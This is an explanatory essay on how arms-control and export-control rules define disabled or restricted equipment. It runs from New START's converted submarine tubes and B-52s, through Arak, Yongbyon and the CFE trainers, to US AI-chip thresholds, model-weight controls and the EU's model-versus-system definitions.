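A gas generator below a Trident II missile pushes it out of the submarine's launch tube before its rocket motor ignites. Without the generator, the tube can still hold a missile but cannot eject it. As Podvig understood the conversion, the Navy removed the gas generators from four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and bolted the tube covers shut. That left 20 of the original 24 tubes usable on each submarine.

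The gas generator meets the test of necessity, since this kind of launcher cannot fire without one. But it would make a poor general definition of a missile launcher. A reader of Podvig's site pointed out that the tubes for the Russian RSM-54 missile have no gas generators, and asked what Russia would have to remove from them. Podvig replied that it would have to remove something, and pointed to the option of devising a new procedure. A rule that names a part works only for machines that have it, so the parties would have needed a separate list for each design. The phrase "critical components" avoided the need for such lists, but it left the two sides to argue about which components were critical.

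The bomber was the B-52H, an American aircraft designed for both nuclear and conventional weapons. The best public description of its conversion comes from a letter that Russia sent to the United States in 2018 and The Wall Street Journal later published. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, a 2026 article on a military news site, quotes the letter's list of changes. Workers removed a "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box, mounted a plate to block the switch's location, took out cable connectors and capped bundles of wire. The aircraft kept its engines, bomb bay and wings, and could still fly conventional missions at the same range.

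*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026), a paper for the Nautilus Institute, traces what happened to the 41 converted bombers. Thirty were in the active fleet, ten were in long-term storage in Arizona, and one had been lost in an accident. The Air Force had begun the conversions by September 2015 and finished them no later than March 2017.

The United States relied heavily on these conversions to meet the treaty's limits. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, attributed the latest American reductions to the conversion of bombers and the loss of launch tubes on submarines. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in February 2018, exactly the number allowed. If the 56 tubes and 41 bombers had still counted, the total would have been 897.

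The effect on the warhead count was smaller, because New START counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. An actual count would have been zero, since neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so converting one lowered the warhead count by one but cut the bomber force's capacity by up to 20 missiles.

### What Russia could and could not confirm

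Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met its own limits, and in the same statement objected to the American conversions. Its Foreign Ministry repeated the objection in October. In a statement carried by TASS (2018), the ministry said the American figures should show that the United States had reached the agreed levels, but "We cannot verify that." This is a weaker charge than saying that Russia had found a missile in a converted tube.

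According to Podvig, the United States responded that nothing in New START explicitly required a conversion to be irreversible, and that while the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes still could not launch missiles. American officials did not dispute that the Navy could reverse the conversion.

Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right. The Protocol gave Russia a right to confirm the results, and he took this to mean that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. He argued that if the Navy could put the generator back and unbolt the cover, the tube could still take a missile and should count as a "non-deployed launcher", the treaty's term for an empty one. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes, or something similar. He noted that the treaty required a demonstration if the procedure was ambiguous, but did not require the demonstration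 to be convincing.

On 18 April 2018 he corrected himself after rereading the Protocol, which allowed conversion by "any of the procedures" on its list. The list included both blocking the tube and removing the gas generator, and the United States could choose either. He concluded that Russia's case was perhaps weaker than he had thought, though he still saw some merit in it.

The correction shows that the Navy could choose to remove the generator, but it does not settle the dispute. The tube still had to be incapable of launching a missile, and Russia had to be able to confirm this. The two countries disagree about what Russia was entitled to confirm. An inspector can confirm that the generator is missing and the cover is bolted. This is enough on the American reading, because a tube in that condition cannot launch a missile. On the Russian reading, the inspector also needs grounds to believe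 that the tube will stay that way, which looking at the tube does not provide.

The American reading fits the treaty's wording better. The Russian reading has some support in the reason for counting empty launchers, which was to limit how many each side could fill quickly. An empty tube only needs a missile loaded, but the owner of a converted tube must first unbolt the cover and install a gas generator. Those extra steps give the other side useful warning only if they take long enough. Podvig acknowledged that the work might not be trivial but did not estimate how long it would take.

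Filling the tubes with concrete would have made the American position easier to defend, but concrete has drawbacks on a submarine. A reader objected that it would affect the boat's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that nobody would have to fill the whole tube. Even a partial filling would have been harder to undo than a few bolts.

Russia also complained about four "training silos" at US missile bases, replicas of real silos on which crews practised. The treaty required each side to count any "full-scale" silo launcher used for training. The United States argued that these silos could not launch a missile and were therefore not full-scale launchers. Podvig largely agreed, but noted that the parties had reported the same silos as training launchers under START, so the United States should show why it now treated them differently. He thought this would be easy, since one of the bases had at some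 point offered the public a tour.

### Why a missing socket is easier to confirm

The bombers posed a harder problem than the submarines. A nuclear weapon on an aircraft needs a connection to the onboard equipment that sends its arming signals. Podvig described the conversion as largely a matter of the socket for this connection. He added that inspectors could also look for the equipment itself, but its absence "is more difficult to verify".

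A socket has to be where the weapon can reach it, so an inspector who knows the layout of a bomb bay or pylon can go to that spot and check for it. But the electronics can be anywhere a cable can run. A box that sends arming signals may look like any other box in the aircraft, and its function may be split between several boxes or performed by software on a computer that also has other tasks. To be sure that the function is absent, the inspector would have to know what every unit does, and no air force would explain that to a rival's officers.

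Scappatura and Tanter think the Russian complaint was that the inspection procedures gave no way to assess whether certain electronic equipment in the weapons bay worked. Inspectors could use a checklist to confirm that the Air Force had done each step, but they could not tell whether the aircraft had permanently lost the function.

The blocking plate on the B-52 was a sensible response to part of the problem, because finding a plate is easier than confirming that a switch is missing everywhere. Inspectors who saw the plate knew that the switch was not in its usual position, but they could not tell from the plate whether a technician had wired a substitute elsewhere. The technicians who had fitted the plate could also remove it.

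An observer can also tell the two kinds of B-52 apart from outside. TWZ reports that the nuclear-capable ones have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. In 2024, the Nautilus Institute published a guide that used open sources to sort the aircraft into nuclear-capable and conventional ones. The United States had already given Russia the same classification under the treaty, according to the guide. But the antennas only show which kind an aircraft is meant to be, so Russia still depended on what its inspectors could see inside for evidence that an aircraft could not carry nuclear weapons.

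### After the inspections stopped

The American answer to Russia depended on continued inspections, which ended before the treaty did. The parties suspended them when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made it harder to resume them. American officials said the remaining disagreement was small. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*, the State Department's Mallory Stewart said the two sides had worked out a confidence-building measure for the submarine tubes, and Russia needed only to inspect the tubes. She said the Russians were "alleging that we are breaching the treaty" but refusing to let the United States show otherwise.

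Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. It also stopped sending notifications, including those on the conversion of weapons, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The United States withheld its own notifications from June 2023 and, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, halted Russian inspections. Russia therefore could not have checked whether the gas generators were still missing during the last part of the treaty's term.

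New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), Russia had suspended the treaty partly because of the "unsatisfactory" way the parties were carrying out some of its provisions. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have brought back the inspections. President Trump first called the offer a good idea and later said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." On 17 February, a senior State Department official told reporters that he knew of no informal agreement to observe the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

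A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 authorised the Secretary of the Air Force to restore nuclear capability to the converted B-52s once New START was no longer in force. Scappatura and Tanter quote the law as requiring any such work to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry (by 7 March 2026) and to end by 31 December 2029, but TWZ reports that the law gave no indication of the time needed. The quoted dates seem more reliable because they match what the Air Force said about the bill before it passed. Both accounts describe the reconversion as optional.

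The Air Force has said that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, told reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at a research institute, thought that the necessary wiring was probably still in the aircraft. He described the original conversion as a hedge against an uncertain future, largely as Russia had suspected.

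Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that the restoration would be very expensive and could disrupt the modernisation of the bombers. The cost claim is hard to accept given the Air Force's estimate, at least for the aircraft themselves. The point about disruption is stronger, because Knight expected to do the work during scheduled maintenance, and Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who ran bomber programmes, noted that the Air Force usually sets that schedule two years ahead.

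If the Air Force converted 30 aircraft at an even pace between March 2026 and the end of 2029, it would finish one about every six weeks. That pace is weak evidence of how fast it could work in an emergency. The Air Force took only about a year and a half to convert 41 bombers the first time, and a government in a crisis would presumably not wait for routine maintenance. Under Paul Nitze's standard, the important figure is how long a hurried refit would take compared with the time between inspections, and the Air Force has not given that figure.

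Scappatura and Tanter calculate that reconversion would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76, and the number of cruise missiles they could carry from 920 to 1,520. They also cite an estimate that only about 500 such missiles are assigned to the force, which 25 fully loaded bombers could carry. In the near term, therefore, the supply of missiles limits how many the force can deliver more than the parts missing from the converted B-52s do. Reconversion would still let the Air Force spread its missiles across more aircraft, so that it would lose fewer missiles with each bomber lost.

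As of February 2026, the Air Force had not announced any decision to reconvert B-52s. Its Global Strike Command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to make the whole fleet nuclear-capable if the president directed it to.

### Trainers, a reactor vessel and a cooling tower

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited how many combat aircraft countries could keep in Europe. The Soviet Union had two-seat training versions of its fighters, such as the MiG-21U, that could also carry weapons. A protocol allowed a country to exclude certain models from its count if it disarmed them completely and certified that it had done so. It also capped how many aircraft could be excluded this way.

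The list of parts to remove covered the hardpoints and launching devices that hold weapons, the cockpit panels for selecting and firing them, and the equipment for aiming and guidance. It also covered electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment. Other countries had the right to inspect the certification, and the owner could not refuse them.

An inspector could walk around the aircraft to check that the hardpoints were gone, and look into the cockpit to check that the weapons panel was gone. The aiming equipment was harder to check because the owner could keep any unit that was integral to navigation or flight control. The same device may help a student pilot find an airfield and a combat pilot find a target. The protocol allowed this overlap because the aircraft might have been useless for training without the device.

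A disarmed trainer is probably easier to rearm than a sawn-up bomber is to rebuild, because it still has an airframe designed to carry weapons. The parties could accept this because each rearmed trainer would have mattered much less than a rebuilt nuclear bomber. A two-seat trainer was usually a modest combat aircraft even with its weapons, and a country would have had to rearm many of them to change the military balance in Europe.

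Iran had to use a more permanent method on its heavy-water reactor at Arak. As originally designed, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for at least one nuclear weapon a year. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with six other powers, Iran had to remove the calandria, the large metal vessel at the reactor's core that holds the fuel channels. It then had to fill the vessel's openings with concrete, so that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could verify that the vessel could never be used in a reactor again. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done this.

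Concrete in a calandria is easy to see and very hard to remove without ruining the vessel, so inspectors did not have to return every few months to check that it was still there. The agreement's text also settled the question that divided the parties to New START, by requiring that the IAEA be able to verify that the vessel could not be used for nuclear purposes again.

But the concrete disabled only one vessel, and Iran could in principle acquire another. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had bought a second set of tubes like the ones it had filled, and had kept quiet about them because the other governments would have demanded that it fill those too. If his account is true, the inspectors were right that the old vessel was useless but lacked an important fact about how quickly Iran could replace it. Iran would still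 have had to build a new vessel around the tubes and install it at a site that the IAEA was watching. It had not started the reactor when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

At Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear centre, the parties aimed only to delay a restart. North Korea agreed in October 2007 to disable three plants there: a small reactor that produced plutonium, a plant that separated the plutonium from used fuel, and a plant that made new fuel. American technicians on site oversaw the work, which included cutting cooling pipes and moving some 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor to a storage pool. American officials said the steps should leave North Korea needing about a year to restart the plants.

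In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. Few acts of disarmament have been as easy to verify, since anyone with a television or a satellite photograph could see that the tower was gone. But the tower was fairly easy to replace, because it only got rid of waste heat and there are other ways to do that.

North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 after the talks broke down. In November it said it had finished separating plutonium from the 8,000 rods, so the separation plant had returned to work within months. The rods, which were the part of Yongbyon closest to becoming a weapon, had been removed from the reactor under the agreement but had stayed in the country.

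North Korea took longer to restart the reactor, partly because it did not announce plans to do so until April 2013. Its engineers cooled the reactor with water from the nearby river instead of rebuilding the tower, and by the end of August satellite images showed steam coming from the turbine building.

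## Export controls on computers, chips and model weights

Since the 1990s, the United States has repeatedly moved its export thresholds for computers and chips, sometimes because ordinary products had become faster and sometimes because a manufacturer had designed a product to fall just below the limit. This has happened under conditions in which component thresholds ought to work well. A government can change its export rules without waiting for a rival to agree, and a laboratory can test an item while the seller still holds it, which no inspector of a foreign missile base can do.

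The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technical information that may need an export licence. Each entry has a code and describes an item, often with a number that the seller can calculate. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Listed items can still be exported if the bureau grants any required licence. It considers each application under a policy that may lean towards approval or towards refusal, which it calls a presumption of denial.

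### Computers that could grow after the sale

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Engineers could calculate the rating from the design without running the machine. From 1996, exporting a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as Russia or China generally required a licence. By 2002 the threshold had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every fifteen months on average. Mass-produced processors were improving so quickly that the old limit would soon have covered ordinary office servers.

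Buyers could also enlarge a computer after the sale. Suppose the limit is 7,000 MTOPS and each processor adds 1,500. A machine with four processors rates 6,000 and needs no licence, but if its cabinet has room for sixteen, the buyer can later raise its rating to 24,000. (The real formula gave less than full credit for added processors, but the problem was the same.) Counting empty slots as well as installed processors would cover such machines, but it would also restrict many whose owners will never fill the slots.

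Later American rules still deal with this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) includes an entry for electronic assemblies that raise performance by combining processors, if they can work in groups of sixteen or more. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers a company's question about computers that contain controlled chips. If inserting a card in a slot pushes a computer over the limit, the bureau treats this as developing or producing a controlled computer, however simple the step.

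In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speeds of the processors in a machine, counting only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions need numbers of that length. AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which adjusted peak performance doesn't count, so the bureau needed a different measure for them.

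### Speed and connections in the 2022 rule

In October 2022 the bureau introduced a threshold for single chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation was at least 4,800. The data rate counted both directions and excluded the chip's connection to working memory.

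The multiplication makes it possible to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number is half as long, so the product stays about the same. In the rule's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Sellers had to use the highest product the chip could achieve, with all its processing elements running at once. They could ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

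The drafters also tried to cover unfamiliar kinds of chips, as the ABM Treaty's drafters had tried to cover unfamiliar technologies with the phrase "other physical principles". Their definition of a "primitive computational unit" included digital multipliers, memristors and devices that compute with light. Each time such a unit updated an output from N inputs, it counted as performing 2N − 1 operations. The limit would therefore cover a new technology without an amendment, as long as someone could count its inputs.

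Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both conditions. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The ABM Treaty's radar limit came from one American radar. The bureau does not say that it based its thresholds on the A100 in the same way, but they closely match that chip.

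The bureau measured the links because developers divide the training of a large model among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Chips with slow links spend more of their time waiting. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, and Nvidia had less to lose by slowing the links. It sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links of the same speed as the A800's. The H800's speed multiplied by bit length came to about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Neither chip needed a licence under 3A090. Georgetown's CSET says Nvidia designed its chips for China around the limit on link speed.

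### Missing circuits, fuses and firmware

Nvidia made the A800 exportable by lowering one specification. A chip designer can do this in several ways, some much easier for the owner to reverse than others.

The designer can leave some of the link circuits out of the silicon. The owner can't add them later, because nobody can build new circuits into a finished chip. To confirm that the circuits are missing, an inspector would have to open a sample, examine it under a microscope and compare it with the manufacturer's layout. A new layout requires an expensive new set of production masks, so a manufacturer will usually prefer to sell a restricted version of a chip it already makes.

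Fuses are a cheaper way to do this. They are tiny elements that the factory permanently alters on each finished chip, which can disable circuits without removing them. Chipmakers routinely use them to sell chips with a few faulty processing units as slower models. An altered fuse is very hard to restore, and if it disables a circuit directly, software cannot switch the circuit back on. But if the fuse only stores a setting that other software reads, modified software may be able to ignore that setting.

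A manufacturer can also cap the speed in firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and leave the hardware unchanged. Anyone who can install different firmware can lift the cap. Users got around Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, for example, which the company introduced on some graphics cards in 2021.

A laboratory that only measures the speed of the links will get the same result in all these cases. To find out whether the owner can restore the speed, it must study design documents or spend a long time trying to defeat the restriction. The 2022 rule partly addressed this by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the threshold speed. It covered a chip that shipped at 400 gigabytes per second but could reach 600 with new firmware. It did not cover a chip without the circuits or, presumably, one with a fuse that no program could override.

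This wording covered the speed a chip could reach after reprogramming, but under a technical note, sellers were to assume the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That is the speed at which the chip is meant to run, which may be lower. Anyone who doubted the manufacturer's claim would have had to investigate the chip itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers another way of restoring a function, the software keys that customers use to unlock some manufacturers' hardware. It classifies these keys under the software entry that corresponds to the hardware's entry, so a company cannot ship a locked machine and treat the key as an ordinary file. This closes a legal gap, but a key is short enough to email, and customs officers are unlikely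 to notice it.

### Processing performance and density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on the transfer rate of links between chips, which made the A800 and H800 subject to control. The bureau told one commenter that it was retaining the transfer rate, but the criteria later in the same document do not include it, and a bureau summary confirms its removal.

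The new rule used total processing performance, or TPP. This was largely the 2022 product with a clearer definition, because companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The basic step in AI arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. If a chip performs M trillion of these steps per second on numbers of b bits, then

TPP = 2 × M × b.

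The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs twice as many steps, which gives the same TPP.

The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The two measures define a group of the most powerful chips, 3A090.a, and a less powerful group, 3A090.b.

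| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has an area of 4,800 / 5.92, or about 811 square millimetres, close to the size of the A100. If a manufacturer divided it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and an area of about 270 square millimetres. Each would be well below the TPP limit, but its density would still be 5.92, so the rule would cover it.

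The 2023 rule also depended on a chip's purpose. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their manufacturers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. The bureau did not want the limits to cover more and more consumer chips as those chips improved. The exemption did not apply above 4,800, so the rule covered high-performing gaming chips, as CSET notes. Sellers could use a licence exception for the less powerful group and for gaming chips above 4,800. Before shipping to China, they had to notify the bureau, which had 25 days to object.

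Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these limits. According to widely reported specifications, it performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 74 trillion steps, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. The less powerful group begins at 2,400. The H20 could still have been covered at that TPP if its density had reached 3.2, but its density is about 2.9 because it reportedly uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing capacity switched off.

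The H20's disabled circuits helped it comply with the rule, because they added area without adding performance. If Nvidia had designed a new 500-square-millimetre chip with the same TPP and no unused circuits, its density would have been 4.7 and the rule would have covered it. Yet the smaller chip would have been better for preventing restoration, because it would have had no disabled circuits to switch back on.

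### Memory bandwidth

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but a chip that runs a finished model may spend much of its time reading the weights from memory. A large language model produces text in small pieces, and the chip has to read most or all of the weights for each piece. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it can read all the weights at most 57 times per second. The A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 29 times. The H20 could therefore produce text for a single user about twice as fast as the A100, although its TPP is less than half the A100's.

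The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each weight it reads for all of them, so calculating speed matters more. Training also depends more on calculating speed. The 2023 thresholds restricted training more effectively than inference, which fit the bureau's stated aim of controlling chips for AI training.

In December 2024 the bureau placed separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the memory mounted beside the processor in AI chips, because advanced models need its capacity and speed. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which comes with this memory attached. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a new threshold, that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be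 granted.

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews applications for China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse.

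The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to published figures. Both limits are just above the MI325X's values, so officials probably chose the products before setting the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | January 2026 case-by-case limits |
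|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered | Below both |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered | Below both |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered | Below both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered | Below both |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered | Below both |

The 2026 rule requires more evidence than the earlier ones. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The laboratory can test a sample if it chooses the sample itself, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch. If a company relabels a faster chip or slows it with firmware, officials can use that explanation to ask how it made the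 change.

Several other conditions apply to the seller and the buyer rather than to the chip. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers, and exports may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, because someone who rents a chip over the internet can use it without possessing it. A laboratory cannot check any of this in advance, so officials will have to rely on records from the exporter and the buyer, and on whatever inspections they can arrange after delivery.

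### How well the chip thresholds worked

A seller can calculate a chip's TPP before shipping it, and the result does not depend on the buyer. The bureau considered this important because China deliberately combines civilian and military research, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell which sales are purely civilian. Under a purpose-based rule, companies would have had to find out how their customers planned to use the chips, which the customers could easily hide.

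But companies found the rules unclear. One told the bureau that only a small group of experts in both chips and export law could fully understand the 2022 version. Another said the rules affected tens of millions of products and pieces of software or technology. The rule had also covered items listed anywhere else on the control list if they matched the thresholds, and company systems could not handle an item with two classifications. The bureau disagreed that so few people could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculation and replaced the open-ended wording about items listed elsewhere with new paragraphs in nine named entries.

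A numerical limit also does not specify which kinds of product it applies to. The bureau told companies that it would not treat a router as a computer under 4A090, even if the router met the performance limits, and that a DNA sequencer containing a controlled chip would not normally count as one either. Another company asked for a similar exemption for ordinary computers with a single controlled chip, but the bureau refused because exporters could then have avoided the rule by putting restricted chips into larger products. In principle, exporters could do the same with sequencers, but buying a sequencer to obtain its chip would be expensive.

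Nvidia broke no rule by designing chips just below the limits. When a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Whether a redesigned chip defeats the purpose of a rule depends on which capabilities the manufacturer reduced, and by how much. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed and only had slower links, which the bureau later decided was too small a reduction. The H20 lost about 85 per cent of the H100's TPP, so a buyer would need almost seven of them to match one H100 in arithmetic, with extra cost, electricity and connections. That is a real restriction on training, but for inference the H20's fast memory makes up for much of the loss.

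Buyers who obtained Nvidia's H800s before the rule changed in 2023 could keep using them. The bureau had put its 2022 rule into effect quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese customers stockpile equipment, but it could not prevent stockpiling through a loophole it had not yet recognised. A limit on each chip also does not restrict how many a buyer can own, which is why proposals for international agreements on data centres use chip counts.

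Substitutes can also make thresholds obsolete. The bureau intended its controls to cover "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself. Commenters warned that the controls would encourage Chinese suppliers and give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American components. The bureau accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill the gap and promised to monitor them. If they can make chips as good as the restricted ones, an American threshold will no longer deny China the capability, though it may still hurt American sellers.

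By January 2026 the ceiling for case-by-case review was more than four times the TPP threshold of 2022. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Changes in technology were also the reason for the increases of the 1990s, but they explain only part of this one. The H200 was not a widely available office machine, and Kessler also argued that selling it to China would strengthen the American technology industry. The government had changed its view of which sales served its interests as well as which chips were advanced.

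### Model weights and the phrase "specially designed"

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, which it called "closed-weight" models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a type of resource threshold that AI statutes also use. It left out published weights, which anyone can already download.

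The entry named a component, but an official could not tell from the component alone whether it was covered. The size of a weights file shows roughly how many weights a model has, but not how much computation the developer used to train it. To apply the rule, the official would have needed training records that only the developer had. A chip is easier to classify because a laboratory can measure its speed.

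Nobody found out how well this would work, because in May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

Other AI models may fall under older and more general language. Control lists cover software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology, meaning technical information, that is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. In an analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that exporters have difficulty applying these terms to AI because some states interpret them more strictly than others, and because the same algorithm can be part of a photo app and of a weapon.

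Suppose a guided missile on a control list uses AI to recognise vehicles. The basic learning algorithm is probably not "required" for the missile, because thousands of unrelated products use the same one. A collection of ordinary photographs is also too general. But if engineers then collect and label thermal images of tanks and train the model to work with the missile's sensor, the result begins to look like software designed for a weapon. Brockmann suggests tracing the stages of development in this way to find the point at which choices about data and training reveal a particular goal. He adds that many arms producers prepare or commission their own data, which makes their models easier to classify.

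The method works less well for a general-purpose model that an army buys on the open market. The developer did not design it for a weapon, even if it performs well in one. Brockmann warns that controlling all such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Control lists also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain. A capable model with published weights may therefore fall outside the general rules for the same reason that it fell outside 4E091.

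"Specially designed" appears in lists of components, but it is partly a purpose-based definition. One company asked the bureau to remove the phrase from its chip rules and use only technical parameters. The bureau refused because it needed the phrase to define the intended scope of the controls. In those rules, at least, the phrase refers back to a chip or machine with measurable performance. With a general AI model, there is often no such controlled product for the phrase to refer to.

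Enforcement is also harder for models than for chips. Customs officers can inspect a crate of processors, but a developer can send weights abroad over the internet without any inspection. According to Brockmann, authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits with digital forensics, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. He proposes that governments publish guidance on how they interpret the two phrases and list particular technologies, such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters. Those parameters would give exporters definite limits to check against, but the buyer of a model just below a limit might be able to push it over the limit with further training.

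## Training-compute and capability thresholds for AI models

The European Union, California and New York use training computation to decide which AI models to regulate most strictly. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the two states use 10²⁶. Training computation is a convenient legal test because developers can estimate it before training starts, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Some developers also set capability thresholds, which depend on what a finished model can do. Measured capability can change a great deal with the software around the model and the way testers score its attempts.

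### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on suppliers of AI models and suppliers of AI systems, so a company that alters a product needs to know which it has altered. The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that need further parts, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. A system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Act also defines general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not define AI models in general.

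Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions derive from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2024 memorandum describes a model in five different ways, including as a component of a system and as a representation of the outside world. Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact specification of how a computer applies those parameters to an input. They define a system as one or more models, an interface, and whatever else connects or surrounds them.

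| Part | Does it belong to the model? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes |
| Adapter: a small set of extra trained numbers attached to the weights | Yes |
| System prompt: the developer's standing instructions | No |
| Database that the software searches while answering | No |
| Memory and planning software of an AI agent | No |
| Filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs | Unclear if the filter itself contains trained parameters |

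The last row shows how hard it is to draw the boundary between model and system. Sun and colleagues count some trained filters as part of the model in their analysis of components, but later in the paper they treat filters as parts of the system. They also leave open whether the tools an agent can use belong to the system.

Under these definitions, a company that gives a model a web browser, a memory file and permission to run programs has built a new system around an unchanged model. It takes on no duties as a supplier of the model. Its duties for the system depend mainly on intended use, because the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its supplier intends it for certain purposes, such as recruitment or border control. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general model to a jet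 engine that could go into many aircraft. A company might try to avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, but the Commission's draft guidelines would treat the parts together as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a lawyers' summary.

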